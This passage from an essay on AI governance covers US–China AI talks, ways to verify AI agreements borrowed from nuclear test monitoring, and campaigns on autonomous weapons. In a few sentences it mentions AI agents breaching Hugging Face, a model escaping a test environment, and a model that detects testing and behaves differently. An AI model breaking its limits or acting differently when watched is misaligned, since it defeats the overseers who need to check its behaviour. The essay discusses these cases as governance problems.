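Two days earlier CNN had reported a case that such notification might cover. That spring an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly said the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already airborne to support a boarding when a senior analyst realised the mistake. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, suggests that CNN's story led to the incident channel. Neither government has made that connection, and they had agreed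 months earlier to hold talks.

The two governments published separate texts of their September agreement, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The White House text used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text kept "AI". Neither quoted passage defines an incident. According to Huxiu, the two sides had not yet agreed who decides whether a threat is serious enough to report.

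The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, where Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent then told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

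| | In writing | Only reported |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments will exchange views on risks and benefits, next in November (China) or by November (US) | US chip export controls are not on the agenda |
| Incident channel | Both agreed to set one up | It would cover serious threats to national security |
| Humans in military decisions | Nothing in the statements after Shenzhen | Bessent's account of what the leaders agreed |

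The channel is a confidence-building measure. The Venice signatories had asked for emergency preparedness two years earlier, but that does not show that their request led to the channel. Officials already had a precedent in the hotline that Washington and Moscow have had since 1963, and the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gave them a new reason to want one for AI. Scientists could have more influence on questions the two texts leave open, such as whether a model that escapes a test environment but harms nobody counts as an incident, and what a government can report about it without revealing how the model works.

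*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency occurs. Unofficial meetings can help build that habit because they can continue when a dispute over trade or Taiwan interrupts official contact.

### Obstacles to AI talks

Travel restrictions can make it hard for American and Chinese scientists to meet. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to America. Organisers can hold talks in a third country such as Singapore or Britain, but employers and governments can still refuse scientists permission to attend.

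Export rules restrict what participants can discuss. Under American rules, giving a foreigner controlled technical information can count as an export, even in conversation. China proposed its own controls on AI technology in October 2026. Both countries exempt much published research, so scientists can discuss public work fairly safely. Discussing unpublished evaluations or newly discovered attacks is riskier, though these might be what the other side most needs to understand.

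Company secrecy may be an even greater obstacle. Physicists could explain why decoys defeat missile defences without revealing a weapon's design, and many had advised their governments on the real systems. The four founders of IDAIS hold university posts, while the most capable models belong to companies that guard their methods from competitors and foreign states. Academics can propose a definition of an AI incident, but the engineers most likely to notice one work for those companies and may need their employer's permission to discuss it.

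## Developing ways to verify an agreement

Unofficial talks can produce a limit that both governments like, but neither is likely to keep to it without a way of finding out whether the other is cheating. This is largely a measurement problem, and researchers can work on it before any treaty exists. For each proposed limit they need to establish:

- what exactly the agreement bans
- what trace a violation leaves
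- how often a method misses violations or raises false alarms
- what the method reveals that a state wants to keep secret

Scientists have the longest experience of this with nuclear tests.

### Telling explosions from earthquakes

In July and August 1958, experts from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva to work out how to check a ban on nuclear tests. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and instruments thousands of kilometres away can record both. The experts agreed that about 170 land stations and ten ships would have a good chance of identifying explosions down to about five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States carried out more underground tests that autumn, and its scientists concluded from the results that the experts' estimate was too optimistic. Other scientists calculated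 that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

Inspectors would therefore have to visit the sites of suspicious events. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven visits a year and the Soviets offered two or three. They never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty banned tests everywhere except underground.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a network records 5,000 natural events a year in one country and mistakes 0.1 per cent of them for explosions. That produces five false alarms a year. If the country also carries out one secret test, which the network has a 90 per cent chance of recognising, the network would raise an average of 5.9 alarms, of which 0.9, or about 15 per cent, would be real. Most alarms would be false even though the network classifies 99.9 per cent of natural events correctly, because natural events greatly outnumber tests.

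An alarm is therefore a reason to inspect rather than proof of cheating. If the network flags the test, there will be about six alarms, including the real one. Seven inspections would cover them all, but three chosen at random would include the real one only half the time, cutting the overall chance of catching the test from 90 to 45 per cent. Looking for smaller explosions would produce more false alarms, because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. With 50,000 events and the same error rates, fewer than 2 per cent of alarms would be real.

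False alarms happen in practice too. On 1 August 1986, instruments recorded a disturbance near the Soviet test site on Novaya Zemlya, where earthquakes are rare. The Soviet Union claimed at the time to have stopped testing. Recordings from stations in the region were not enough to identify the disturbance. According to Smith, in *Geosciences*, recordings from farther away later showed that it was an earthquake.

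### American instruments at a Soviet test site

That summer American seismologists were already working in Kazakhstan, under the agreement between Thomas Cochran's environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that in July they installed the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes three stations around the site, with plans to put more sensitive instruments in boreholes about 90 metres deep. These instruments would detect explosions at the site as small as a few tons. The council expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year.

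It also planned three stations around the American site in Nevada. The Reagan administration would not let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed locations unless they also watched a demonstration of a rival measuring technique it preferred. The council decided to go ahead without the visits.

The project was meant to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, so the council was not a neutral judge of its success. The project had some political effect. On 8 August the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, and the council says the project had persuaded some moderate members that Soviet attitudes were changing. Congress dropped the measure before it became law.

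### How officials used uncertainty

The administration's preferred technique was for a different agreement, a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. Seismometers around the world could easily detect an explosion that large, but estimating its size was harder. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains that American estimates in the 1970s had a "factor-of-2" uncertainty, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

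A formula based on Nevada tests also systematically overestimates explosions elsewhere, because the hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves. It gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska. In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted that estimates of Soviet tests needed correcting, but they recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to be sure of not underestimating the explosions. The remaining error made lawful tests near the limit look like violations. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, although with the best correction every Soviet test was within the range expected of a state that complied.

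Better measurements were possible. If *n* independent methods each have a factor-of-2 uncertainty, combining them reduces the factor to 2^(1/√*n*), or about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. But the administration favoured CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushes it. They have to install the cable in advance, so CORRTEX can't detect a secret test. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that opponents of a test ban regarded this as an advantage, because time spent on CORRTEX delayed a full ban.

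In a joint experiment in Nevada that year, CORRTEX reportedly measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140 kilotons. The excess was within CORRTEX's stated margin of error, but Washington had accused the Soviet Union of violations over tests whose measured excess was also within the margin of error.

Van der Vink and Paine had a stake in this dispute. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, and van der Vink for a university consortium that ran seismic stations in the Soviet Union. However, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also concluded in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX.

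### Twenty years of preparation

Other seismologists were preparing for a complete ban on nuclear tests, which governments had not yet agreed to negotiate. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries. The group designed a worldwide system for sharing seismic data and tested it in three trials. In the first, in 1984, participating countries mainly exchanged short summaries of what their stations had recorded. In the second, in 1991, they exchanged the recordings as well. In the third, which began in 1995, stations sent data continuously to a prototype international centre near Washington.

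When formal negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in 1994, diplomats could start from a monitoring system that engineers were already building. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996. Its network was to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The stations pick up vibrations in the ground, sea and air, and sample the air for radioactive material. In 2006 the network detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which was smaller than one kiloton. Research stations provide further data, an arrangement that van der Vink compared to a "neighborhood watch" in a press release by the US National Science Foundation (NSF, 1996).

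### Counting neutrons from a missile

Nuclear inspectors also had to tell permitted weapons from banned ones without learning how they worked. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of a neutron detector that could distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, from the permitted SS-25, which carried one. The plutonium in a warhead emits neutrons, some of which pass through the missile's canister, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. Inspectors could therefore measure known examples of both missiles and compare later readings with those measurements.

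A neutron count reveals little about a warhead's design, but a detailed measurement of its gamma rays could reveal much more. Weapons laboratories therefore later developed "information barriers", devices that analyse a sensitive measurement internally and display only whether it passes. Some proposals apply the same idea to AI models.

### Counting AI chips and finding data centres

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider rules for AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Each state would declare what its data centres had done. The other side would check that the declaration was true, that it covered everything the known data centres had done, and that there were no hidden data centres.

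New chips are fairly easy to count because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines they require. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) suggests that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, researchers had traced 15.7 million to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. Satellite images can help to find the data centres that house the chips. A data centre with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 uses about ten megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment. One program for classifying satellite images identified every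 data centre in its sample above that size but missed all four below it. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like a hospital's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. A state that tried to hide a data centre might be able to conceal a much larger one.

Satellites might be good enough to enforce a loose limit on training runs but not a strict one, which could be exceeded with far fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compare draft agreements that would ban training runs above totals ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 arithmetic operations. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1,000 of them would reach the lower limit in about 29 days, while even 10,000 would need about eight years to reach the higher one. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed to train a dangerous model, so a limit would have to become stricter over time.

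### Checking where chips are

The United States already wants to know whether its chips have reached China illegally, so methods for locating them are relatively advanced. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate several methods they think the government could introduce within about a year.

| Method | What happens | Maturity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
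| Shipping records | Auditors trace a sample of chips from factory to owner | Relatively established | Low |
| Visits | Inspectors compare serial numbers with records | Established | High |
| Video | Auditors watch through cameras or direct staff who carry one | Relatively established | Medium |
| Random returns | Owners send selected chips to a nearby US office within a day or two | Novel | High |
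| Response times | A server measures how long a chip takes to answer | Novel | High |

Inspectors can detect illegal resale without checking every chip by asking a company to return chips chosen at random. If the company has illegally resold 10 per cent of its chips, 30 random requests have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it has resold 1 per cent, the chance is only 26 per cent.

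A chip's response time limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. A signal covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond and has to travel both ways, so a chip that answers a server within ten milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A secret key inside the chip proves which chip answered. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Smugglers could distort the timing or try to take over a server, and the method can't find a chip that is switched off. *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that such a system would generate useful leads at a feasible cost, but warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

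The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking chips is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association told Congress in March 2026 that the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act were "potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that staff from Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

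These methods let the United States police its own exports. An agreement between rivals would also have to satisfy China, which has little reason to trust tracking servers run by an American company or US-approved auditors.

### Inspecting data centres

Physical visits are the most familiar method, but people can deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and prepared non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial numbers, for an inspection. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors can guard against this by checking people's identities in advance, switching machines on and verifying the chips' identities cryptographically.

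Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that audit visits should be random or at very short notice, because a company could prepare for the "periodic" audits the bill calls for. With remote inspections, a company might replace the real feed with AI-generated video, so auditors would have to give staff unpredictable instructions.

Inspectors can also look for undeclared chips by comparing a data centre's electricity use with what its declared chips should need, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests. But in a data centre with 100,000 chips, another 1,000 of the same kind would raise electricity use by only about 1 per cent, which normal variation could hide.

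Inspecting declared sites is not enough. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected Iraq's declared sites and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme. It later began to use a wider range of information about each country.

### Checking what a computer did

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether it is training a banned model or running a permitted one. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to find out:

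- The chips record their own activity and sign the record. This reveals most, but each side has to trust that the other's chips contain no hidden features, and insecure chips may need replacing.
- Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips. Engineers could add some versions to existing equipment, but nobody yet has a reliable way to work out from the traffic that a cluster did only what its owner declared.
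- Sensors measure power use or other physical signals, and inspectors repeat samples of the declared work on a separate computer. Small violations could disappear within the margin of error.

Checking a declaration by repeating the work is difficult because the same AI calculation can give slightly different results on two runs. Inspectors have to allow some difference, which a dishonest operator might exploit. The operator might also design data or code so that a false declaration passes the test.

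Researchers are trying to reduce the need for trust in any one chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of the data that enters and leaves a cluster. The fingerprints would provide evidence of what the computers had done, though inspectors would need other tools to decide whether the work was legal.

A simpler approach is to make banned work difficult. Training a large model usually requires its chips to exchange data very quickly, while running a finished one needs less communication. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, therefore includes possible restrictions on the connections between chips. New training methods that need less communication would reduce this difference.

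Most of these verification methods are not ready for a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties most need, including meters inside chips and proofs of how a model was trained, are still at the research stage. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying are available now, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

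Combining verification methods helps if they fail independently. But a state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so thorough monitoring of declared data centres achieves little if hidden ones are easy to run.

### Testing a model without revealing it

An agreement might also require states to test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone design a biological weapon. A rival state would want to confirm the results without relying on the owner's report, but the owner would not want to give it access that would let it copy the model.

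A trusted execution environment may avoid this problem. It is a protected part of a computer that hides the code and data inside it, even from the machine's owner, and produces a signed record of what it ran. Inspectors could submit test questions and receive answers with proof of which model produced them, without seeing the model's weights. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates this as a near-term option because the underlying technology is already in commercial use. However, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents such a service for its models.

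The method does not prove that the model inside the protected hardware is the one its owner uses elsewhere, or that the tests are good enough to find the danger. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Each side would have to trust the makers of the hardware, which is difficult if they are all in one country.

### Why cyber capabilities are harder

Limits on software are harder to verify than limits on advanced computing hardware, which inspectors can count and test. Rand (2023) points out in *Reducing Strategic Risks of Advanced Computing Technologies* that software leaves no physical object to track, and even its definitions are often unclear. A small team can write malware on ordinary computers and store copies anywhere, so deleting one in front of an inspector does not show that the others are gone. A state that let inspectors see its zero-days could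 also lose the ability to use them.

Researchers and diplomats have therefore mostly proposed limits on what states do rather than on what they possess. In 2015 a UN group of experts that included Americans, Russians and Chinese agreed that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime or attack the teams that respond to computer emergencies. A violation leaves evidence on the victim's computers, which investigators can compare with earlier attacks. But attackers can plant false evidence. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained clues pointing to North Korea, although the American and British governments later blamed Russia.

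Cryptography may also help states to reduce their stockpiles of software vulnerabilities. In 2023 the computer scientist Thomas Reinhold and colleagues proposed ExTRUST, a system that would let states compare secret lists of vulnerabilities and learn only which ones they have in common. A flaw that two rivals both know gives neither an exclusive advantage, so they might agree to report it to the maker. The system would find a match only if both states described the flaw in the same way, and states could leave their most valuable flaws off their lists. ExTRUST could therefore help willing states to disarm a little, but it could not verify a limit on how many vulnerabilities each state holds.

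Rand recommends that governments start with steps they can take alone, such as clearer definitions, measures of performance and strict tests before they deploy a system. Tests would reduce accidents even if rivals did nothing. They would also give governments a more realistic idea of what a technology can do, and so less reason to build up their own forces in response to exaggerated claims.

### Verification without political will

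The most serious objection to this research is that governments refuse agreements because they want the weapons, and use verification as an excuse. Van der Vink and Paine think this happened with nuclear testing. In 1979 the Soviet Union accepted an American proposal for a seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, but the United States withheld the equipment after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In the 1980s American officials complained that they had no data from inside the Soviet Union while opposing the stations that would have supplied it.

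Better technology made these objections harder to defend, as the House vote in 1986 suggests, but it did not overcome them by itself. The Group of Scientific Experts is also a good argument for starting early. It had worked for 18 years by the time negotiations began, and the treaty was ready less than three years later. If the seismologists had waited for political support, the opportunity might have passed before they had a system to offer. Even so, the treaty has never formally taken effect, because it still needs ratification by several countries, including the United States and China.

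Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries do not need to trust each other if each is confident enough that the other is also under restraint. Verification research could provide some of that confidence if both sides believe the results. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by researchers from China and several other countries, discusses how to achieve this and considers joint work on verification tools.

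Such work could start small, as it did in Kazakhstan. Baker and colleagues recommend building small computer clusters that both sides can physically secure, and inviting experts to try to cheat the monitoring. American and Chinese engineers could do this with an old open-weight model, which neither side would need to protect.

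## Campaigning for limits on autonomous weapons and superintelligence

Tools for checking an agreement are of little use until governments want an agreement. Some researchers campaign to create that demand. Their signatures have no legal force, so the researchers depend on journalists, charities and sympathetic governments to pursue the matter.

A campaign usually begins with a statement short enough for many experts to sign, which means leaving out most of what they disagree about. Well-known signatories attract press coverage, which gives politicians a reason to care. A few sympathetic governments then raise the subject in a forum where states negotiate. Finally, diplomats write a text and have to settle everything the original statement left out. Vague wording makes a statement easier to sign but gives the diplomats little guidance.

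Campaigners against landmines won a treaty banning them in about five years. They first tried the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members restrict weapons they consider indiscriminate or needlessly cruel. The members decide by consensus, and in 1996 they could agree only on weak new rules for mines. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate outside the CCW, and 122 states signed a ban in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and five countries that border Russia have recently left.

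### The International Committee for Robot Arms Control

In September 2009 the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow met in Sheffield and founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). They wanted a ban on armed machines that choose their own targets, and limits on the range and weapons of remotely piloted ones, but no government was negotiating about either.

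Little happened at the UN for three years. Then, in November 2012, Human Rights Watch called for a ban, and in April 2013 it launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with ICRAC and other groups. The following month Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to pause development in a report that cited Sharkey's work. That autumn ICRAC collected signatures from more than 270 experts from 37 countries. In November the members of the CCW agreed to hold talks, and Sharkey was an invited speaker when these opened in May 2014.

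This is fairly good evidence that researchers helped put the subject on the agenda. Sharkey had been warning about armed robots since 2007, before any large organisation took an interest. But the UN acted only after human rights groups took up the cause. These groups already knew the diplomats and had worked on landmines. One of them, the British organisation Article 36, coined the campaign's best-known phrase, "meaningful human control".

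### The open letters of 2015 and 2017

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, released an open letter on autonomous weapons at an AI conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. More than 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed it, as did Stephen Hawking and many others. The signatories argued that because autonomous weapons need no rare materials, they would become cheap enough for terrorists and dictators once a major power developed them. They also feared that such weapons would turn the public against AI, and pointed out that most chemists and biologists do not want to build chemical or biological weapons.

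The letter's signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". This wording made the letter easier to sign, because "offensive" excluded the automatic guns that defend ships from missiles and each reader could decide how much control was meaningful.

In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk, wrote to the CCW's members. The letter asked diplomats only to find a way to protect people from the dangers of autonomous weapons, though newspapers reported that the signatories wanted a ban. They released it on the day the first formal session of government experts had been due to open. The session had been postponed until November because some states had not paid their dues.

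The talks began in 2014, a year before the first letter, so neither letter can have started them. In December 2016, eight months before the founders wrote, states had already decided to set up the formal expert group. The letters brought publicity and made it harder for governments to dismiss the worry as science fiction.

Researchers had a more direct effect on a university. In early 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, opened a laboratory with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who had helped to organise both letters, got more than 50 colleagues in 30 countries to announce a boycott. Within days KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control", and the boycott ended. KAIST said it had never meant to build such weapons, so the researchers may have gained only a promise,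 though one that used the campaign's own words. Such a boycott would put less pressure on a defence ministry, which does not need foreign colleagues as a university does.

### What counts as autonomous

After the letters, diplomats still faced the hard problem of defining autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines them in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. This definition is broad enough to include landmines if read literally.

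Other definitions are so narrow that they cover almost no weapons. British military doctrine in 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand a commander's broader intent, which no weapon could do. In 2018 China listed the essential features of an autonomous weapon, one of which was that nobody could stop it once it had started. A state could therefore support a ban on weapons that met China's definition and continue to build almost any weapon that a person could switch off.

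Researchers can describe a weapon's autonomy more precisely than with a yes or no by using properties that engineers can specify, such as how long it searches, over what area, for which kinds of target, and whether its operator can call it back. A missile that spends two minutes looking for a warship in one square kilometre of sea raises few of the worries raised by a drone that hunts for people across a city all day, even if both choose their targets unaided.

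By September 2026 governments had agreed on a text. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had accepted a definition after talks led by the Netherlands, though they did not publish it at the time. Campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it.

### A ban, human control or no new law

Researchers disagree about what rules the law should set once it has a definition. Stuart Russell, one of the organisers of the 2015 letter, supports a ban because, he argues, autonomy removes a limit on the size of an attack. If each drone needs a pilot, an army needs 10,000 pilots to launch 10,000 drones at once. Without that requirement, a small group with enough money could kill on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction.

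Opponents of a ban reply that nobody could enforce it. The only difference between a piloted drone and an autonomous one may be a software update, which an inspector would not see and an army could install on the first day of a war. This objection is serious, and limits on malware are hard to verify for much the same reasons. It is weaker for large-scale production, because even if a state might hide the software, a ban would make it harder for companies to advertise and export swarms of small drones for killing people, leaving fewer for terrorists to buy.

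Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the ICRC and the UN want to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that target people. The ICRC would regulate all other autonomous weapons so that humans keep control, according to Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*. Under this proposal, ship defences could stay in service, and commanders would remain responsible for attacks whose results they could foresee.

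Human control becomes a formality if an operator has only seconds to approve each target. Since 2012 the Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that lets officials decide what is appropriate in each case. Limits on how long and where a weapon can operate, and on what types of target it can attack, would be stricter because they apply to the design and the mission even if the operator is tired or overruled. But a rival would find it very hard to confirm that anyone had followed them in battle.

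The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who debated Sharkey at the 2014 talks, thinks that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. He argues that a robot does not panic or seek revenge. It also need not protect itself, so it can wait to be sure of its target when soldiers under fire often cannot. Arkin has still supported a pause until machines can follow the laws of war at least as well as people. Governments that oppose new law make a similar argument about precision but usually leave out his call for a pause.

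Greater precision might not mean fewer civilian deaths. Suppose soldiers kill ten civilians in every 100 attacks and machines kill five. If commanders order three times as many attacks because they no longer risk their own troops, the machines kill 15. Sharkey and others also doubt that software can recognise a surrendering soldier or a farmer with a rifle. Much of the benefit does not require autonomy, since the same software could advise a human operator or block a shot that looked unlawful.

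That last reply works only if the operator can stay in contact with the weapon. In Ukraine both sides jam radio links, which is a main reason for letting drones finish an attack alone. Arkin's case therefore depends on evidence that armies rarely publish, such as how often their systems mistake civilians for fighters. Without that evidence, the ICRC's position has an advantage, because it restricts the weapons most likely to kill civilians and still allows those used against missiles and vehicles.

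### Votes in the General Assembly

Progress under the CCW was slow. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023) notes that nearly ten years of discussions had produced an outline of non-binding prohibitions and limits. Later that year Austria and 43 co-sponsors took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. Its resolutions on such matters do not bind states, but they show how many states want faster talks.

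A resolution goes first to the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then to the full Assembly.

| | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

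In the first of these votes, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against and China abstained, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The United Nations listed Belarus, North Korea and Russia as the opponents in 2024. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour in committee (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

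Support for the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons has been high and roughly constant. Votes in favour rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024, but the 2023 count had fallen from 164 within two months, probably because delegations were absent late in December. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the last five votes of 2024 to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, none of which is a major maker of such weapons.

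The resolutions also asked for little. In 2023 states requested a report from the secretary-general and invited the scientific community, among others, to submit views for it, which gave researchers a formal way to be heard. The 2025 resolution went further, calling on the CCW's expert group to finish its work with a view to future negotiations (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). A government could vote for any of these resolutions and still oppose a treaty, and the United States voted for the 2023 one.

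States agreed less on a subject closer to the nuclear powers' interests. The United Nations reported that a 2025 resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems passed in committee by 118 votes to 9, with France, Israel and Russia among the opponents.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years, and campaigners had treated the seventh, in Geneva, as the best chance of starting negotiations. Since 2024 the expert group had been revising a draft listing the elements of a possible agreement. In September 2025, 42 states had called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

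The conference began with a dispute over the rights of campaign groups and independent experts, who attend as observers (Arete News, 2026, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked delegates in a video message to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on one.

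They failed, and on 21 November the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States wanted voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing humanitarian law sufficient. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

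Under the consensus rule, those 98 could not outvote the two. Even if each of the CCW's 128 parties independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, at least one would object about 72 per cent of the time. The actual objectors are easier to predict, since they include the states with the most to gain from the weapons.

The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist and AI researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had "agreed it is sufficient to just talk about the issue", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Both views have some merit. The group's previous task was to formulate elements of an instrument, and it may now draft the instrument. But any member can still block the draft in 2028, and by then armies will have had two more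 years to build and use the weapons.

Supporters of a ban could negotiate outside the CCW, as Canada did over landmines. The UN General Assembly can also open treaty talks by a vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. A ban on autonomous weapons without the United States or Russia would not directly make a crisis between them less dangerous. It might still influence them, because a treaty can stigmatise a weapon among allies and suppliers. The United States restricted its use of landmines for years without joining the ban, but in 2024 it supplied them to Ukraine.

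### The 2025 appeals on red lines and superintelligence

Two appeals in 2025 dealt with AI in general. On 22 September the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa presented the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people had signed it, including ten Nobel laureates, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and individual employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and on how to enforce this. It gave examples, such as AI controlling nuclear weapons or copying itself, but left the choice to governments.

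Two days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied at the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. By early December 2026, with the deadline less than a month away, governments had announced no such agreement. The US–China understanding on human involvement in military decisions, reported after the Shenzhen summit, resembles a red line but is unwritten.

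The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao signed, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, and Prince Harry. The number of signatures later passed 100,000.

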